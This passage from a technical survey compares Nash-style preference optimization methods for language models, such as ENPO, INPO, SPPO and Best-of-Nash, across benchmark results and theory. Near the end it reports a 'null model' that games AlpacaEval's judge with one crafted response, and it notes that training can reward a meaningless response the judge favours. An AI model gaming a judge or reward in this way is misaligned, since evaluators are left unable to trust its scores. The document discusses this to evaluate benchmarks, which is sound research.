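Online IPO and SPPO would get stuck in the same way, since they also sample from the current policy. DNO can escape this if its teacher happens to write the strong response. The concentrability coefficient in DNO's theorem does not reflect this problem, because it concerns only the next policy. With a small step size, the exact update barely changes the probability of the strong response, so staying at the reference fits almost perfectly in every round.

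### Choosing what to sample

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), the algorithm that Nan and colleagues propose, trains a second policy, the explorer, to supply informative responses. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and add them to all the pairs collected so far.
2. Estimate every stored response's win rate against the current policy, using fresh opponents.
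3. Fit the next policy to the differences in win rates with a squared loss. An extra term rewards it for keeping the current policy's own samples likely, which holds it close to that policy.
4. Choose a new explorer whose responses would best reveal what the data have left undetermined.

For the last step, let D(y) be the log-ratio between the newly fitted policy and some alternative policy. The algorithm searches over explorers and alternatives for the largest value of

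(average D on the current policy's samples − average D on the explorer's responses)² / (λ + Σ [D(y) − D(y′)]²),

where the sum runs over the stored pairs, averaged within each round, and λ is a positive constant. The denominator is small when the stored pairs cannot tell the two policies apart. In the three-response case, an alternative that favours the strong response fits all the common–common pairs perfectly, so an explorer that writes the strong response scores highly.

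Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows roughly as √T, without the exponential factor. Regret here is the total by which the best fixed rival would have beaten ENPO's policies after penalties. The duality gap of the average policy therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The bound also contains a coefficient for how often new explorers can find disagreements that the old data missed, and the bound is useful only if this coefficient is moderate. The number of comparisons in round t grows as t³ and reaches about a million in round 100. The search over all policies in step 4 is also impractical for a language model.

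A second variant, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), has a stronger guarantee. The sum of its duality gaps grows only with log T, and the bound is proportional to 1/τ rather than exponential in 1/τ. But BENPO must fit an explicit preference model, solve the regularised game in every round, and search all possible responses for the one whose comparison is most uncertain. According to Nan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues had already achieved logarithmic regret, but with an exponential factor under the KL penalty.

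The version they trained, Direct ENPO (DENPO), replaces the search with a DPO loss. It relabels the stored pairs so that the winner is the response whose probability rose more in the latest update, then trains the explorer on them. The explorer therefore goes further in the direction the policy has just moved, rather than toward gaps in the data. In the three-response case, DENPO would probably get stuck as INPO does, because its explorer also starts as the reference and learns nothing from identical responses.

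The experiments compared DENPO with the INPO runs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier, using 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The table shows average win rates in per cent. XPO, an exploratory version of DPO, scored 40.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 45.3 on Arena-Hard.

| Step size η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
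| 133 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 267 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 533 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 1,067 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

At the smallest step size, DENPO has no advantage. It does far better at large step sizes, where INPO breaks down, but the term that keeps it near the current policy could explain that difference without any exploration. The paper reports no run with only one of the two additions. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. A reward model was the judge in training, so the game had no cycles.

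DENPO also used 15.9 GPU-hours per round, compared with 7.2 for INPO. To match DENPO's total computation, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds. It ended at 37.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 46.5% for DENPO after three. But INPO had reached 45.2% at an earlier checkpoint, so most of the final gap comes from INPO's later decline.

### Batches that go stale

Even a batch that covers the right responses becomes outdated as the policy changes. Its win rates are measured against the policy at the start of the round, as the exact update requires, but they may no longer hold against the policy that training has reached. When preferences form a cycle, old win rates can rank responses in the wrong order. In the A, B, C example, A's win rate against the starting policy is 0.11 higher than C's. After two exact updates with η = 4, the policy answers A 75% of the time, and C's win rate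 is 0.06 higher than A's. Training on pairs from the first batch would still raise A's probability relative to C's. ENPO avoids this by remeasuring the win rates of stored responses every round, whereas DNO replays earlier pairs with their original labels.

A fixed reward does not depend on the opponent, so its ranking of responses never goes out of date. The experiments below all use fixed rewards and therefore can't measure the effect of outdated rankings. They test only whether a model learns less from responses it no longer tends to write.

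The most recent evidence suggests that moderate delays do little harm. In the 2026 experiments of Ritter and colleagues, a one-response loss worked with data up to 400 updates old. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model generating the responses received the latest weights. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, all in per cent.

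| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7 |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |

Offline training is clearly worse, especially on chat, where it trails fully online training by 30 points, or by more than 20 with GPT-4o as the judge. The differences among the refreshed runs are small and follow no consistent order. GRPO, which sampled new responses for every update, did about as well as online DPO on mathematics and somewhat worse on AlpacaEval.

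The batched Nash methods have delays in this range. In the experiments of Nan and colleagues, a round of INPO took 109 updates, close to the longest delay that Lanchantin and colleagues tested on mathematics. On chat, Lanchantin and colleagues tested delays only up to 10, so their results don't show whether a delay of 100 is equally harmless there. The number of updates is also only a rough measure of staleness, because a higher learning rate changes the policy more per update.

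*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline training remains worth studying, particularly with losses other than DPO's. But online training can need less data. *LIONs* (2024) started from a model trained with DPO on 10,000 offline pairs and found that 10,000 online samples brought it to about the level of offline DPO on 100,000 pairs. It also suggests that such gains are limited, because pairs that a model generates itself are unlikely to teach it new knowledge or skills.

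## What the comparisons show

Most of the results come from papers that introduce a method and test it in settings that suit it. A fairer test trains several methods from the same starting model and evaluates them all with the same outside judge. Several papers have done this, though they usually include a method of their own in the comparison.

### INPO's 2024 comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained models with iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO, starting each from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and the average score on six academic tests.

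| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Academic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 | 55.5 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | – |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| SPPO | preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 59.5 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | – |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 60.0 |

With the preference model, INPO scores 9.8 points higher than SPPO on AlpacaEval and 8.6 points higher on Arena-Hard, differences too large to be sampling error. SPPO scores higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard. The averages across the six academic tests are close, and INPO's small lead over iterative DPO comes almost entirely from two tests, one on following explicit instructions and one on avoiding common misconceptions.

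The preference model generally produced better results than the reward model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that general preferences matter, though the gains may have another cause. INPO beats iterative DPO by 14.1 points when both use the preference model and by 9.3 when both use the reward model. A reward model puts every response on a single scale, so those 9.3 points have nothing to do with preference cycles. The other 4.8 points may not either. Zhang and colleagues note that the preference model also does better on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, and a more accurate judge would help even if preferences were transitive.

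Tuning is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO, from 10 to 500, and implemented both baselines from their public code. When they repeated the comparison from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gaps were smaller:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Academic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.8 | 21.2 | 57.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 35.4 | 37.1 | 57.2 |
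| SPPO | 39.2 | 37.9 | 57.5 |
| INPO | 41.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 |

When training starts from the Instruct model, INPO leads SPPO by only 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model has less room to improve because it has already been through RLHF. But INPO ends at nearly the same score from either starting point, while SPPO ends 6.4 points higher from the Instruct model. Wu and colleagues developed SPPO on instruction-tuned models, so its public settings may suit that starting point better.

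The academic average hardly changes in this second experiment, although INPO gains 17 points on AlpacaEval. On the test of explicit instructions, INPO's score falls from 47.6 to 42.6, and the other two methods also score lower.

### Repeating the results

Later papers re-ran some of these methods as baselines, with very different amounts of tuning.

| Study | Starting models | Methods re-run | Tuning | Scores |
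|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B | SPPO | SPPO at its defaults, their own penalty tuned for each model | one per setting |
| Nan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | INPO, XPO | four step sizes each for INPO and their own method | mean of three runs |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | SPPO, online DPO | learning rate only for these two | single runs |
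| Ahmed and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | Nash-MD | two strengths of their own method | one per setting |

Later runs have reproduced the original gains fairly well. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO, using a step size of 133 and a different training judge, and its AlpacaEval score rose by 17.2 points, compared with 17.0 in Zhang and colleagues' original run. SPPO raised the same model's score by 15.9 points in the original SPPO paper and by 14.4 in Zhang and colleagues' run. On Mistral-7B, Tang and colleagues' best SPPO checkpoint scored 29.2%, compared with 28.5% in the original paper.

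The same methods can also leave a model worse than it started, as happened in Tsai and colleagues' SPPO run and in Nan and colleagues' INPO runs at the largest step size. INPO's best and worst settings differed by 19 points on AlpacaEval, more than the 14.1 points between INPO and iterative DPO in the 2024 table. A large lead over a baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline's settings were also tuned.

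Tang and colleagues usefully checked whether three rounds were too few for SPPO by running it for nine, and its best checkpoint was still the third. But they tuned RSPO much more, varying both the type and the strength of its penalty. They intended the combined KL penalty, with which RSPO reached 35.4% on Mistral-7B, to raise the length-controlled win rate, the score they emphasise. With a χ² penalty, RSPO reached 30.0%, less than a point above their best SPPO checkpoint.

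Nan and colleagues' comparison of INPO with DENPO is fairer, because they tuned and repeated both methods in the same way. DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval, with a standard error of about 0.9 based on the spread across runs. The lead is 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4-Turbo. Three runs per method are too few to rule out chance, especially because Nan and colleagues chose the best settings using the same benchmark scores, though they consider chance an unlikely explanation.

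DENPO also selects its training data differently from INPO, which could explain part of the lead. DENPO trains on one pair for every prompt, while INPO chose from eight responses and kept only the 70% of candidate pairs with the widest reward gaps.

### How much comes from the loss

A better preference model can improve results as much as a better loss. On Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues found that SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model performed about as well as RSPO, which adds a tuned penalty to SPPO but used the much smaller PairRM.

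High scores also do not require a preference game. SimPO, an offline relative of DPO that assumes a scalar reward, scored 32.1% on Mistral-7B in Tang and colleagues' comparison, ahead of SPPO. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Meng and colleagues in which SimPO scored 44.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. INPO scored 41.8% and RSPO 43.7% from the same model. The training data and judges differed, so SimPO may not be the better method, but it reached these scores without self-play.

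*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses no training loss. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash algorithm samples 64 responses from an unmodified model and has a preference model compare every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons. It then solves the resulting game exactly and samples the answer from the solution. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, reaches an approximate solution through repeated optimistic updates. The normalising constant is a sum of only 64 terms, so it can be computed directly and needs no substitute.

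The comparisons used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and 100 test prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the answers with reference answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Method | TL;DR summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

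On the summaries, sampling with a judge brought the starting model to about the level of a version trained with DPO. The standard error with 100 prompts can be as large as five points, so the test cannot detect small differences between the two. The result suggests that sampling and a judge can provide much of the gain that people usually get from training, though this requires 64 responses for every prompt. The size of the judge mattered little here, as PairRM did about as well as a model 20 times larger.

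### Tests against the theory

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model with a fixed opponent, so they cannot show whether the model has reached equilibrium. Direct comparisons between trained models give slightly better evidence of this, and they can rank the models differently. With PairRM as the judge, IPO beat SPPO despite scoring lower on AlpacaEval.

Ahmed and colleagues built 60 games small enough to test policies exactly. Each game had three responses whose preferences formed a cycle, with two strong preferences and one narrow enough to be a mistake. They then computed the worst result each policy could get if an opponent chose both its own responses and a small change to the preferences. On average, Nash-MD fell about 0.032 short of the best possible value, while a policy trained for the same amount of uncertainty fell only 0.0014 short. The most cautious policy, which was trained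 for too much uncertainty, did worse than Nash-MD when the preferences changed only slightly.

Their language-model experiment has no such exact answer, and its result depends heavily on the judge. The table shows how often three outside judges preferred the robust model's summaries to Nash-MD's at two values of ρ, the amount of uncertainty allowed in training.

| ρ in training | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
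|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 favours the smaller value and Nemotron-3 strongly favours the larger one.

In another experiment, on continuations of film reviews, Ahmed and colleagues report "win rates" of 77% to 99% for the robust policy. They sampled 600 versions of the preferences, and the win rate is the share of versions under which the robust policy won at least half of the comparisons. A policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every version would therefore score 100%.

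An inaccurate judge also limits what any algorithm can achieve. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap can be as large as εC/(2√2) whatever the algorithm does, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error and C is one over the starting model's smallest response probability. For ten equally likely responses and an error of one percentage point, this gap is 0.035. The proof puts all of the error on one pair, so a judge that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the comparison that determines the equilibrium. In this example, the judge rates the first response as beating every other by 3.5 percentage points, when the second may actually beat the first by the same margin.

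Best-of-Nash guarantees a gap of at most 3εC, or 0.30 in this example, if it draws enough samples. But C is enormous over all possible texts, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful, like REBEL's for general preferences. With a scalar reward, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of the coverage coefficient, and that coefficient is for one target policy instead of every possible rival. Poor coverage by the starting model therefore does more damage in the preference game.

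### How common cycles are

Ahmed and colleagues also measured how far PairRM's preferences depart from a scalar reward. On real model-written summaries, 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip decided every pair. The closest Bradley-Terry model differed from PairRM's probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

PairRM was the training judge for SPPO and for most of the RSPO results, so the game those methods were trained on was probably nearly transitive, at least if chat responses behave like summaries. PairRM's preferences are also much closer to a strict ranking than to the coin flips that Wu and colleagues used to justify SPPO's constant.

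Even a small part of the preferences that no score explains can matter in theory. At INPO's penalty strength, the condition under which repeated best replies converge quickly requires that part to be well below 0.2 percentage points. The 3.1-point average is more than 15 times as large, though the comparison is rough because the average comes from a different kind of fit.

Evidence from people is harder to apply. Zhang and colleagues cite May (1954) and Tversky (1969) as evidence of intransitive human choices, but these psychological studies long predate chatbots. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that cycles are very likely under a certain random model of preferences. That result applies only if the model is realistic, and cycles can be rare even if one exists somewhere among many responses. The cycles described earlier, in the HelpSteer matrices and in judges'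 verdicts, may also come largely from switched criteria and near-ties.

These comparisons don't rule out strong preference cycles on questions where groups of people disagree. Most of their training and test data comes from general chat prompts, which are poorly suited to revealing such cycles.

### What an AlpacaEval score measures

AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled ranking of models agrees closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes, which is the usual argument for using the benchmark. This agreement holds across a broad range of models, but it may not hold for small models trained for several rounds on the judgments of a model similar to AlpacaEval's judge.

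INPO's own results give reason to doubt the AlpacaEval comparisons. The best 8-billion-parameter INPO model scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 34.4%. On Arena-Hard, which consists of harder technical problems, it scored 37.8%, behind Claude 3 Opus at 60.4% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 41.1%. Tsai and colleagues make a similar point about SimPO, whose 8-billion-parameter model also outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama on AlpacaEval. They conclude that beating a larger model on that benchmark isn't by itself evidence of a better algorithm.

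They also cite a more extreme case from Zheng and colleagues (2025). A "null model" reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving every prompt the same response, which was crafted to trick the judge. A model can therefore score very high without answering any of the questions, though there is no reason to think that INPO or SPPO learned anything like this attack.

It also points to a problem that better optimisation cannot solve. If the training judge preferred one meaningless response to every other, always giving that response would be a Nash policy of the judge's game, and a more exact algorithm would be more likely to find it. In practice, a model would have to sample such a response before training could reinforce it, and a strong enough reference penalty would discourage it.

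Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Before further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9% in Wu and colleagues' paper, 24.8% in Zhang and colleagues' and 28.6% in Nan and colleagues'. Nan and colleagues' figure rises to 34.8% when the judge is GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4-Turbo. These differences are as large as many of the claimed improvements, so a method's gain over its own starting model is more meaningful than its final score.

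### Use in released models

Tang and colleagues tested the published third-round SPPO checkpoint on Arena-Hard themselves, but Tsai and colleagues could not find even a public implementation of DNO.

A close relative of SPPO's loss has been used to train much larger models, Kimi K1.5 and K2, but it maximises a reward and does not involve a preference game.

The language models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters. Even the 2026 papers by Tang and Nan start from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which date from 2023 and 2024. The results are weak evidence of how the losses would rank on today's largest models, which give much better responses before this training and need judges that can tell those responses apart.
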